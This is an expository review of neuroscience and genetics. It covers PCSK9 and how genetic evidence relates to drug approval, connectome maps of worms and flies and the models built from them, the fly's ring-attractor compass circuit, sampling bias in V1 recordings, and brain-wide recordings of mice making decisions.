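If too much PCSK9 raises cholesterol, people with too little should have low cholesterol. Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and their colleagues tested this in 2005 by sequencing the gene in 128 people with very low LDL cholesterol. They found two mutations that disable it. About 2% of African Americans carry one of them, and their LDL cholesterol is about 40% lower on average. In 2006, the group reported that in another study, black participants with these mutations had 88% less coronary heart disease over 15 years. The 2005 study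 was a candidate-gene study that worked. Family studies had already identified the gene, mouse experiments had indicated the direction of the effect, and the effect was large.

European and American regulators approved the first two drugs that block PCSK9 in 2015, 12 years after the discovery in families. In a trial of 27,564 people, one of the drugs lowered LDL cholesterol by 59% but reduced serious cardiovascular events by only 15% over about two years. The mutations lower cholesterol for life, so they are a better guide to whether a drug will work than to how much it will help over a few years. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* calls PCSK9 an outlier among genetic successes.

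### Genetic support and drug approval

BCL11A and PCSK9 may be exceptional, so the more useful question for drug companies is how much genetic evidence helps on average. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, examined 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease that companies had worked on since 2000. They counted a pair as having genetic support if researchers had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar trait. They then calculated

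$$\text{relative success} = \frac{\text{share of supported pairs that succeed}}{\text{share of unsupported pairs that succeed}}$$

Drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from the first clinical trials to approval. If 10% of unsupported programmes succeed, about 26% of supported ones do, so most still fail. This ratio, called relative success, was 3.7 for genes that cause rare inherited diseases. It was above 2 for every source of genetic evidence and usually highest in the later trials, which test whether a drug works.

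The size of a variant's effect made no significant difference. A common variant may change a gene's activity only slightly, whereas a drug can nearly block the protein. Minikel and colleagues mention HMGCR, the target of statins, as an example. So the tiny effects found in very large scans can still point to useful targets.

The figure depends partly on which trials the researchers count. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, reproduced the result with different software and obtained 2.63. Replacing the commercial trial database with a curated public one gave 2.92. With a much larger collection pooled from several public sources, relative success was only about 1.5 to 1.6. This is partly because a larger share of the pooled pairs counted as successes, which leaves less room for a high ratio. The pooled records were also less precise about which disease each drug was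 meant to treat.

The comparison can't show that companies will more than double their success rate by choosing targets from genome-wide scans. In most cases, researchers discovered the genetic support only after the programme had begun. Companies had chosen these targets for other reasons, often including a good understanding of the biology, and an obscure gene from a scan may not have the same advantages. The few programmes that did begin with genetic evidence mostly concerned rare inherited diseases. Programmes with genetic support from the beginning took an average of 13 years to reach a first trial and 21 to reach approval, so the PCSK9 and BCL11A programmes were relatively quick.

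A relative success of 2.6 also does not mean that an associated gene is likely to become a drug target. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues found approved drugs for four of the 19 genes that cause rare inherited forms, but for only one of 217 further genes from scans before 2020 and two of 645 from later scans. Some of the other genes may yet become targets, but many may be hard for any drug to act on.

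The analysis also doesn't account for whether a drug should block a gene's protein or boost it, and it relies on automatic gene assignments that can be wrong, as with FTO. Relative success was higher when confidence in these assignments was higher, so errors may have made genetic evidence look less useful than it is. Bias could also make it look more useful than it is. Tsepilov and colleagues trained their program partly on genes that advanced clinical trials had supported, so using the program's results to predict clinical success would be partly circular unless those genes were left out.

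A drug can also work without genetic support, so the failure of a candidate gene does not mean that its protein is a bad target. Minikel and colleagues list the serotonin transporter among the targets of drugs that relieve symptoms in many conditions. Antidepressants that block it are widely used, although 5-HTTLPR had no detectable effect on depression.

### Exploratory and targeted steps

| Gene | Search that found the region | Decisive experiment | Time from signal to mechanism |
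|---|---|---|---|
| FTO (IRX3 and IRX5) | Genome-wide scan, 2007 | Editing one letter in human fat cells, 2015 | 8 years |
| C4 | Genome-wide scans, 2009 | Removing C4 from mice, 2016 | 7 years, with the link to illness unproven |
| BCL11A | Genome-wide scan, 2007 | Reducing BCL11A in developing red cells, 2008 | 1 year |
| PCSK9 | Tracing DNA through families, 1999 | Raising PCSK9 in mouse livers, 2004 | 5 years, or 1 from finding the gene |

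In all four cases, geneticists found the region through an exploratory search across the genome, though for PCSK9 they used families instead of common variants. The decisive experiments were all targeted, since researchers had to choose a gene, a cell type and an outcome before running them. Some steps in between were also exploratory, such as the check of 127 tissue and cell samples for FTO.

Researchers found mechanisms fastest when they could measure an outcome only a few steps from the gene. They can measure fetal haemoglobin in the same cells where BCL11A acts, and a change in blood cholesterol soon after PCSK9 rises in the liver. Knowing a precise location in the genome saved less work for obesity and schizophrenia, which are many steps from any gene, as depression is from the serotonin transporter.

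The mistake about FTO happened in the targeted stage. The scan had correctly identified a stretch of DNA, but researchers then assumed that the variants there acted on FTO, the gene they lay in. This was also a candidate-gene hypothesis, based on position instead of biology. Mouse experiments seemed to confirm it, but they tested whether FTO affects weight, not whether the variants affect FTO.

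## The complete wiring diagrams of the worm and the fly

Geneticists took seven years to discover that the obesity variants in FTO act on a different gene, partly because nobody had a map of which stretches of DNA control which genes. Neuroscientists who build connectomes want a comparable map of the nervous system before anyone picks a circuit to study. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) contrast this with the work of Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the anatomist who made the classic drawings of neurons and who drew only the connections that fitted the pathway he wanted to illustrate. A connectome is meant to include every connection, so it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about which ones matter, but this makes a pathway much harder to pick out.

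### From tissue to wiring diagram

The branches of neurons are too thin for an ordinary light microscope, so researchers stain the tissue, cut it into slices about a thousandth as thick as a hair, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Some laboratories instead photograph the top of an uncut block, shave off a layer and repeat. Both methods produce a stack of images. Researchers follow the outline of each neuron from one image to the next and mark the synapses where it meets other neurons.

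People originally did all of this tracing by hand. Neural networks trained on hand-traced examples now do most of it, but they sometimes cut a neuron into pieces or fuse two neurons into one. Attaching a branch to the wrong neuron also assigns all of the branch's synapses to that neuron. Human proofreaders look for these errors and correct them.

### The worm

The first animal with a mapped nervous system was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the map in 1986, after more than a decade of work. Gerry Rubin, then a student at the same laboratory, recalls in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that the team bought a giant computer for the tracing, realized after about two years that it was far too weak, and switched to photographic prints and coloured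 markers. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, the map still had a major gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's underside.

The map was part of a plan to connect the worm's genes, nervous system and behaviour. Jain and Lichtman credit the wider project with landmark discoveries about how cells develop and die, but say that the planned synthesis has been elusive. *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, a 2019 review, describes the map as a useful source of hypotheses about individual neurons, but states that the map cannot predict how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour.

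An image of a synapse doesn't reliably show whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how strongly. If each connection in a circuit of 30 could be excitatory or inhibitory, there are more than a billion possible combinations, even ignoring their strengths. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to other cells without crossing a synapse, and these don't appear in a wiring diagram.

Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder discussed the limits of wiring diagrams in *From the Connectome to Brain Function* (2013), using the worm and a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls a crab's stomach. Chemicals called neuromodulators can make the crab's neurons produce different rhythms without changing the wiring. Bargmann and Marder considered a wiring diagram necessary but not sufficient for understanding a circuit.

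### Anatomy and signals in the worm

A decade later, Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how well the worm's anatomy predicts the signals between its neurons (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). They engineered worms in which light could activate any neuron and a fluorescent protein showed which neurons were active. They held 113 worms still, activated one neuron every 30 seconds, and recorded how the others responded. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. By their strict criteria, 1,310 pairs were functionally connected, meaning activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, directly or through intermediate neurons.

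To find out what the anatomy would predict, they simulated the same experiment. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, and its sign on which genes the neurons use. Pairs with a large predicted response did tend to have a larger measured one. But the predictions were poor overall, as shown by the statistic

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

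where y is a pair's measured response, ŷ is the predicted response and ȳ is the average response of all pairs. A perfect prediction gives 1. The anatomical model scored below 0, so it did worse than a guess that every pair has the average response. The researchers then let the model choose whatever strengths and signs fitted the measurements best, without adding any connections. Agreement improved but remained poor.

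Some of the missing signals travelled outside the synapses. The neuron RID, for example, strongly affected three types of neuron that it has no direct connection to. The shortest routes to them relied on single synapses found in only one of four mapped worms. The responses weakened or disappeared in mutant worms that cannot release certain signalling chemicals properly. Across the head, 53 pairs of neurons were connected in normal worms but not in the mutants.

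Randi and colleagues expect that more pairs communicate in this way, but the 53 they found are only 4% of the functional connections. The anatomical model made poor predictions even in the mutants, so some of the disagreement may come from wrong assumptions in the simulation. The engineered worms were also much less active than normal ones, so their signals may have been unusual. But some of the disagreement doesn't depend on the simulation, since many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse between them showed no functional connection.

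The measured signals also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did, because Randi and colleagues had measured how neurons affect one another, while the anatomists had recorded only where they touch. This atlas too came from a broad search, with no theory about which neurons mattered. Simulations based on wiring still tend to leave out the signals between unconnected neurons, and *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* acknowledges this omission in its own model.

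### The fly brain

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, and it can walk, fly, navigate and form long-term memories. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the whole brain of an adult female fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Software did the initial tracing, and professional proofreaders, fly researchers and volunteers then spent about 33 person-years correcting it.

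Even this map is incomplete. The software detected about 130 million synapses, but the researchers could not assign both sides to a proofread neuron for more than half of them. Most of the unassigned ones lie on tiny twigs that nobody has reattached to their neurons. The map also leaves out electrical synapses, where current flows directly between cells, because the images were not sharp enough to show them.

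Strong connections should survive these losses. Dorkenwald and colleagues usually count two neurons as connected if the map shows at least five synapses between them. If each real synapse has a 42% chance of appearing in the map, independently of the others, a connection with 20 real synapses will pass this threshold about 97% of the time, but one with 10 will pass only about 42% of the time. Real losses aren't independent, because when a twig is missing from the map, all of its synapses are missing too.

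A map of a single animal could also reflect that animal's peculiarities. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared the new map with an earlier one of part of another fly's brain. The numbers of most cell types and the strong connections were largely the same, but the number of synapses in a connection varied a lot, even between the two halves of one brain. In a region used for learning, one fly had almost twice as many cells of the most common type as the other.

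### Predictions from the fly's wiring

Two models published in 2024 combined the fly's wiring with knowledge about what the circuit does. They predicted the behavior of the fly's neurons much better than the worm's anatomy had predicted the behavior of the worm's neurons.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part of the visual system that detects motion. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, connected as in the fly. They did not know how quickly each neuron responds or how strong a single synapse is, so they left these as free parameters. They assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, which left only 734 parameters to find, compared with more than a million without knowing the wiring. They then trained the network to estimate motion in videos, without using any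 recordings from real neurons.

Because the same wiring might support several solutions, the researchers trained 50 versions of the model and focused on the 10 that estimated motion best. Some visual neurons respond more when light brightens, and others when it dims. The typical prediction of the 10 models was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference was already known. The models also correctly identified two groups of cells, T4 and T5, as motion detectors, and their predictions broadly agreed with the results of 26 earlier studies.

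The models needed both the correct wiring and the training. Models with the correct wiring but random values for the free parameters predicted the preference for brighter or darker light well, but not the preferred direction of motion. Trained models given only a coarse diagram of which types of cell connect to which made poor predictions. Even with the correct wiring and training, the 50 versions differed on one type of T4 cell. It preferred upward motion in some versions, as in real flies, downward motion in others, and neither in others. The versions that matched real flies had a slightly lower average error on the videos than the other two groups (5.297, compared with 5.316 and 5.357).

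The approach might work less well for other circuits. Lappalainen and colleagues tested it on artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits, where they could check every unit's activity. When units had only 10% of the possible connections, a model given the connections but not their strengths predicted the units' activity with a typical correlation of 0.85. With 80% of the possible connections, the correlation fell to 0.38. It stayed above 0.9 if the model was also given estimates of the strengths. Researchers also have to know what a circuit is for to train a model on its task, and decades of experiments had already established this for motion vision.

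Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, needed no training. They simulated more than 125,000 neurons of the fly brain with simple equations. If v is a neuron's voltage above its resting level and g is the input it receives, then

$$T\,\frac{dv}{dt} = g - v, \qquad \tau\,\frac{dg}{dt} = -g$$

where T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, g in each neuron it connects to rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, or falls by that amount if the first neuron is inhibitory. The receiving neuron fires if v reaches 7 millivolts. Solving the equations shows that about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire. The 0.275 was the only free parameter, and the other values came from earlier research. Another program had estimated from the images which chemical each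 neuron releases, and this determined whether the neuron was excitatory or inhibitory.

When Shiu and colleagues simulated activating the fly's sugar-tasting neurons, the signal reached MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the mouthparts. This happened in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 with shuffled connection strengths.

They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the mouthparts moved. The model predicted movement for 11 types and was right about 10 of them. It predicted no movement for the other 95 and was wrong about four. The model therefore found 10 of the 14 types that caused movement, with only one false alarm. This is more informative than its overall accuracy of 95%, because a model that always predicted no movement would have scored 87%.

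Of the 164 predictions the team tested, 91% were consistent with the experiments, or 84% without this screen. The model correctly predicted that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e would suppress feeding in real flies. This was unexpected because earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt.

The model also showed why researchers can't predict a circuit's behaviour from its direct connections alone. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would strongly activate the grooming neuron, and recordings confirmed this. In the simulation, the other group also excited three inhibitory neurons that cancelled its effect, but nobody had yet tested this explanation in flies.

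Most of the model's clear failures involved inhibition or neuromodulators. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so an inhibitory neuron has no effect unless other neurons are already active. In a real fly, inhibiting an inhibitory neuron can let a third neuron fire and cause movement. Shiu and colleagues therefore expect the model to do badly on circuits with a lot of background inhibition or signalling outside synapses. A similar model had already reproduced activity in the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing.

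These tests don't show that wiring is more informative in flies than in worms, because Randi and colleagues compared the size of responses across most of the worm's head, whereas Shiu and colleagues mostly made yes-or-no predictions about well-studied circuits. Earlier experiments had identified which neurons taste sugar and which one moves the mouthparts, so the model only had to predict what happens in between. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) made a riskier prediction, inferring from the wiring that six types of visual neuron help flies perceive shapes. He left this for experiments to test.

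### Mouse cortex and a second fly

In 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had shown videos to the living mouse and recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons. They compared wiring and activity in the same animal and found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to be connected. But a cubic millimetre is far less than 1% of a mouse brain. A map of a human sample of the same size covers about a millionth of the human brain. Jain and Lichtman report that it contains axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's signals) tied in knots, which nobody had thought to look for.

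In September 2026, researchers at Google and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the counterpart of our spinal cord. Popular AI (2026), in *Fruit fly brain AI is real*, reports about 166,700 neurons, and International Business Times reports more than 300 million connections. People soon posted videos in which the fly's brain apparently played computer games or traded cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a complete path from sensation to movement. Beat Saber is a game in which players hit blocks in time to music. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration said that it was overtrained on a single track and made little use of what the fly saw.

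Researchers at Janelia made a more serious attempt to connect the wiring to a body. According to Xu Yue (许悦), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (2026), they linked motor neurons to each of 96 leg muscles in a simulated fly, and sensory neurons to thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted the fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity patterns like those in living flies. Activating these neurons also made the simulated fly turn. The team presented the model at a conference in November 2026 but had not yet released it, so other researchers could not check it.

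The startup Eon Systems had announced a fly brain in a simulated body that March. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that Eon's published brain model was based on the one by Shiu and colleagues, and that the company had not released the new part, which linked the brain to the body. Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years. At the rate of the 2024 fly project, proofreading a map of that size would take about 17,000 person-years. Better software should reduce this, but mouse neurons are larger than fly neurons and have more synapses.

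### Prediction as a form of understanding

Jain, who leads Google's connectomics team, and Lichtman, a neuroscientist at Harvard, think that AI will do more than speed up the tracing. Evolution produced the brain by adding one accidental change to another, so there may be no simple account of it that a person could work out by studying the wiring. They therefore suggest that scientists understand a circuit if they can

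- simulate its activity under a wide range of conditions,
- predict what will happen if they silence neurons or cut connections, and
- generate artificial connectomes that are indistinguishable from real ones.

They expect AI models to do much of this work, including estimating the strengths of synapses and other properties that the images don't show.

By this standard, Shiu and colleagues have begun to understand how flies feed and groom, while the anatomical model of the worm falls short. The second test is the most demanding in one respect, because it requires a model to get causes right. A polygenic score for height would fail it, because many of the variants in the score do not themselves affect height. Similarly, an AI model trained only on recordings of brain activity could predict that activity well but be wrong about the effect of silencing a neuron.

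But a model could pass the first two tests without explaining much. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording studied the MOS 6502, a chip from the 1970s with about 3,500 transistors. Hobbyists had photographed it under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, much as neuroscientists do for brains. This let Jonas and Kording simulate every transistor as the chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They treated the games as the chip's behaviour and applied standard methods from neuroscience to see whether they would reveal how the chip works.

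One method was to disable each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of a brain. Many transistors made no difference when disabled, many others were necessary for all three games, and some were necessary for only one. The transistors perform general operations, such as parts of addition, so disabling one can stop a game that depends on its operation without affecting games that may not need it. A neuroscientist might have wrongly concluded from these results that the chip had *Donkey Kong* transistors.

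Jonas and Kording also looked for correlations between the transistors' activity and the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. Some transistors were strongly related to brightness, although none of them has the function of representing it. When they averaged the activity over regions of the chip, they found rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these rhythms did not help explain how the chip computes either.

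The simulation could predict the chip's activity and the effect of removing any transistor, so it would pass Jain and Lichtman's first two tests. Jonas and Kording still needed the engineers' account of registers, adders and instructions to explain what the transistors were doing. A brain may have no such account, as Jain and Lichtman suspect, but the chip shows that an accurate simulation neither rules one out nor reveals it.

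*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, objects that a chip is a misleading test. Engineers keep hardware and software separate so that the same program can run on different hardware and the same hardware can run any program, so there is little reason for a transistor to correspond to anything in a game. Brains develop and learn through gradual changes to neurons that have to keep working together, and the essay suggests this ties the activity of individual neurons more closely to the outside world. Neuroscientists have found neurons that respond to a particular celebrity, and have erased specific memories in animals. Artificial neural networks also learn through gradual changes, which the essay argues is why similar methods reveal more in language models than in the chip.

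This is a good reason to expect more meaningful correlations in a brain than in a chip. But the essay presents the explanation as a guess, and the explanation doesn't help a researcher decide whether a particular correlation or lesion result is misleading. Jonas and Kording could tell that their *Donkey Kong* transistors were a mistake because they already knew what the transistors did. According to the essay, neuroscientists can find activity that tracks the world, and can sometimes change behaviour by altering it, but cannot yet explain a brain as completely as engineers can explain a chip.

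## Chosen neurons and brain-wide recordings

By the mid-1990s, neuroscientists had a detailed theory of how a rat's brain tracks which way its head is pointing. About 20 years later, researchers confirmed the theory's main predictions in the fruit fly by recording from one type of neuron and then manipulating it. They completed a wiring diagram of the circuit only afterwards.

### The ring-attractor theory

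In 1984, James Ranck reported that some cells in the rat brain fire only when the rat's head points in a particular direction, wherever the rat is standing. In *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*, Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues write that a typical head direction cell responds over a range of about 90 degrees. It keeps its preferred direction for some time in complete darkness, though with a gradual drift, so it can't depend only on what the rat sees. Whenever researchers recorded from two cells at once, anything that shifted one cell's preferred direction shifted the other's by the same amount, which suggested that the cells form a single network.

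The theory is easiest to picture with the cells arranged in a circle by preferred direction, although they need not form a circle in the brain. Cells with similar preferred directions excite one another, while cells with very different ones inhibit one another. A group of active neighbours therefore keeps itself going and silences all the other cells. Neuroscientists call this group a bump, and its position on the circle represents the animal's heading. A common way to write such a network is

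$$\tau\,\frac{dr_i}{dt} = -r_i + \Big[\,b + \sum_j w(\theta_i - \theta_j)\,r_j\Big]_+$$

where rᵢ is the firing rate of cell i, θᵢ is its preferred direction, b is a constant background input, and τ sets how quickly the cells respond. The + means that a negative total counts as zero. The connection strength w is positive for cells with similar directions and negative for cells with very different ones. Because w depends only on the difference between two directions, a bump that is stable when it represents north is equally stable when it represents any other heading. An attractor is a state that a network settles into, and this network has a whole ring of them.

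A real circuit has a limited number of neurons, so the ring is only approximate. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* simulated the fly and locust circuits and found that, without input, the bump usually settled into the nearest of a few preferred positions.

Skaggs and colleagues added rotation cells to make the bump turn with the animal. A right-rotation cell fires only when it receives input from the head direction cell at its own position and, at the same time, a signal from the inner ear that the head is turning right. It then excites the head direction cells slightly further to the right, which moves the bump that way. The bump activates the next rotation cells, and this continues until the head stops turning. A faster turn produces a stronger signal, which moves the bump faster.

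Small errors add up, so landmarks must also correct the bump's position. In the model, cells that respond to a landmark at a certain angle gradually strengthen their connections to whichever head direction cells are active at the time. When the rat sees the landmark again, these connections pull the bump back into place. *A coupled attractor model of the rodent head direction system* described another version from the 1990s, which could follow the recorded head movements of rats.

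### Moving the bump in a fly

Seelig and Jayaraman, in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), found such a bump in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the fly's brain. They used earlier genetic and anatomical findings, as well as the theory, to decide where to look. Genetic experiments had suggested that flies need the surrounding region, the central complex, to navigate, and anatomists had described a type of neuron whose cells each extend branches into one wedge of the doughnut.

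Seelig and Jayaraman held a fly's head still under a microscope while the fly walked on a floating ball inside a ring of lights. The lights displayed a scene that rotated as the fly turned the ball. A fluorescent protein showed which neurons were active. The activity formed a single bump, a little over 80 degrees wide, that moved around the doughnut-shaped brain region as the fly turned. The bump was no wider in a complicated scene than in a scene with one stripe, and a scene with two identical stripes still produced only one bump. The neurons therefore represented the fly's heading rather than a map of what it saw.

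In darkness, the bump followed the fly's turns but gradually drifted. When the fly stood still in the dark, the neurons sometimes continued to represent the fly's heading for more than 30 seconds. All this fitted the theory, but the neurons might have been copying the activity of another circuit, or each might have stayed active without input from its neighbours. Seelig and Jayaraman did not yet know how the neurons were connected.

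To test the theory more directly, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, engineered flies in which a laser could activate these neurons, now called compass neurons. They aimed the laser at one part of the ring while the fly flew in place. A new bump appeared there and the old one faded. When they switched the laser off, the new bump stayed for several seconds or drifted slowly away. These experiments counted against several other explanations:

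| Alternative explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron keeps itself active | The old bump remains beside the new one | The old bump disappeared |
| The neurons only copy another circuit | The new bump disappears with the laser light | The new bump remained |
| A bump suppresses others only by blocking their visual input | Two bumps made by laser can coexist | A strong enough second bump always suppressed the first |
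| Neurons compete, but neighbours do not support one another | The bump sometimes jumps to a distant position in the dark | The bump drifted gradually |

Kim and colleagues also compared two versions of the theory. In one, neurons excite only their close neighbours and inhibition is equally strong at all longer distances. In the other, excitation changes smoothly into inhibition around the ring, so moving the bump to the opposite side should take a stronger input than moving it a quarter of the way round. The laser power needed for the two distances did not differ significantly (p = 0.10), which favours the first version. These data, from about 10 flies, don't prove that the required powers are equal, but the estimated input strength also matched the first version and was weaker than the second required.

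Another population of neurons acts as the rotation cells. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* reports that these neurons signal the fly's turning speed and move the bump in darkness. The compass also works with non-visual landmarks. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, the bump stayed aligned with the fly's heading while the fly used the wind to follow the edge of an odour plume.

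In the laser experiments, the bump seldom followed the turns of tethered flies flying in darkness, perhaps because the tether deprived them of normal feedback about their movements. Creating a new bump also did not significantly change the flies' behaviour. The experiments therefore showed how the network stores a heading, but not that the fly steers by it.

### What the wiring diagram added

Researchers had mostly guessed this circuit's connections by seeing which neurons' branches overlapped under a light microscope. Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021), in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, called these connections "a key untested assumption" in most models of the region. They traced the wiring of its roughly 3,000 neurons and found that the compass neurons belong to a network of loops much like a theoretical ring attractor. The map supports the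 theory, but it leaves out electrical synapses and neuropeptide signals, so it doesn't show everything that keeps the bump stable.

Recordings had also helped researchers interpret the anatomy. Two types of neuron in the compass circuit looked identical under a light microscope, and researchers first told them apart by their activity.

The map added most in the fan-shaped body, a neighbouring structure that researchers understood less well. Neurons there appear to receive copies of the bump that are shifted around the circle by different amounts, and the bump seems to have roughly the shape of a sine wave. This shape would be useful for navigation. Suppose each neuron in a ring has a preferred direction θ, and the network represents a movement of length a in direction φ by raising or lowering each neuron's activity by a cos(θ − φ). The network can then combine two movements by adding the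 patterns:

$$a_1\cos(\theta-\varphi_1) + a_2\cos(\theta-\varphi_2) = a\cos(\theta-\varphi)$$

The result is the pattern for the combined movement. For example, three steps north and four steps east give the pattern for five steps about 53 degrees east of north. A fly could use this kind of calculation to work out where it is travelling when the wind pushes it sideways.

*Mapping the fly's 'brain in the brain'*, a commentary on the study, points out that researchers had already described the compass circuit exceptionally well, but that many of the new ideas still need support from recordings. The map mostly confirmed what targeted experiments had established about the compass, and supplied hypotheses about less-studied regions.

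### Why the theory was a good guide

The ring-attractor theory predicted that a whole population of neurons would show a single bump of activity that persists without input and moves gradually. If the fly's neurons had kept two bumps, or had lost the new bump as soon as the laser stopped, the theory would have been wrong however researchers defined their terms. The theory about 5-HTTLPR and depression predicted only that the variant would matter under stress, and researchers could choose among many measures of stress and depression.

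These predictions were also easy to test in the fly. Seelig and Jayaraman could watch the whole population at once, and Kim and colleagues could activate any part of it. The effects were large and appeared repeatedly in the same animals, so 10 to 13 flies were enough for each laser experiment.

The same theory had been much harder to test in the animal that inspired it. Seelig and Jayaraman explain that the mammalian circuit is spread over several parts of the brain. The Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017) reports that scientists still had no definitive evidence of where any ring-attractor cells are in the rat's brain. According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, nobody has yet been able to measure the pattern of connections between mammalian head direction cells, although recent recordings show their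 combined activity moving along a ring-like path.

### Recording the cells that fit

Theory can also mislead researchers when all their recordings are accurate. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first part of the cortex to process most signals from the eyes. In the 1950s and 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that many V1 cells respond to bars or edges at a particular angle. In the standard model that grew out of this work, a cell responds to an image I according to

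$$r = f\Big(\sum_{x,y} K(x,y)\,I(x,y)\Big)$$

where K says how strongly light at each point excites or inhibits the cell, and f converts the total into a firing rate. A cell that prefers vertical bars has positive values of K in a vertical strip and negative values on either side.

In 2005, Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued that neuroscientists knew much less about V1 than this model suggested. Olshausen's slides list biased sampling as the first problem. Researchers usually lowered an electrode into the cortex until they found a cell with large, clear electrical signals, often while showing the animal bars or similar patterns. They could easily miss cells that seldom fire or that respond to something else.

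Suppose 30 of every 100 cells fit the standard model, and researchers find 80% of those but only 10% of the others. They will record 24 cells that fit and seven that do not. About 77% of their recordings will support the model, although it describes only 30% of the cells. Recording more cells in the same way will not correct the error.

The other problems on Olshausen's list could make the error worse. Researchers tested cells with simple bars, spots and gratings, then built theories to explain how the cells responded. A cell's response may also depend on its neighbours and on the rest of the image, so a model that works for a single bar may fail for a natural scene.

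The slides for Olshausen's talk *What the other 85% of V1 is doing* imply that researchers understood about 15% of V1, which is a rough estimate. If researchers sample 40% of the cells fairly, and their model explains 40% of the variation in those cells' responses, it accounts for 16% of the total variation. But some of the variation is random noise that no model could predict, and a model might capture an important principle even if it predicts individual responses poorly. The sampling problem does not depend on the exact percentage.

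Most candidate-gene findings for depression were false, but Hubel and Wiesel's bar-detecting cells are real and easy to find again. Replication would therefore not have exposed the bias that comes from selecting cells that fit the theory. To detect it, researchers have to record from cells they did not select for that reason.

### Recording across a whole brain

The International Brain Laboratory set out to record neural activity across the mouse brain during decision-making. Researchers had normally chosen brain regions based on earlier recordings and known connections, and had used different tasks and analysis methods. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 139 mice that did the same task in 12 laboratories.

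In each trial, an image appeared on the left or right of a screen and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned a drop of water. The image was sometimes faint and sometimes absent, in which case the mouse had to guess. One side was correct in 80% of trials for a while, then the other was, so a mouse could guess better by learning which side was currently more likely. The mice were right in 81% of all trials and 59% of those without a visible image.

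The researchers made 699 insertions with thin probes that each had many recording sites. They followed a grid that covered one side of the brain and reached 279 areas, instead of aiming only at regions they expected to matter. *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience*, the project's original plan, called for a second laboratory to repeat the recordings at each location. In the end, every laboratory recorded from one shared location in every mouse to check that their results agreed.

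Meshulam and colleagues report 621,733 neurons in total, but this includes signals that mix several neurons. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of these from 201 regions. The researchers tested neurons individually and also trained decoders, which are probes for brain recordings, to predict task events from each region's activity. They set the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the regions they reported, at 1%.

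The side on which the image appeared affected only 0.5% of neurons in the first tenth of a second. In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, 4% of neurons fired differently depending on which way the mouse was about to turn it. These neurons were spread across the cortex and many deeper regions. Some of the strongest choice signals came from the hindbrain, including parts of the medulla, which earlier studies of visual decisions had mostly neglected.

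Movement and reward signals were even more widespread. A decoder could predict the wheel's speed from activity in 163 of the 201 regions, and could use activity in nearly any region to detect whether the mouse had just received a reward. The reward result may largely reflect licking, since activity in many regions rose and fell about 10 times a second, in time with the mouse's tongue.

### Decodable signals and their use

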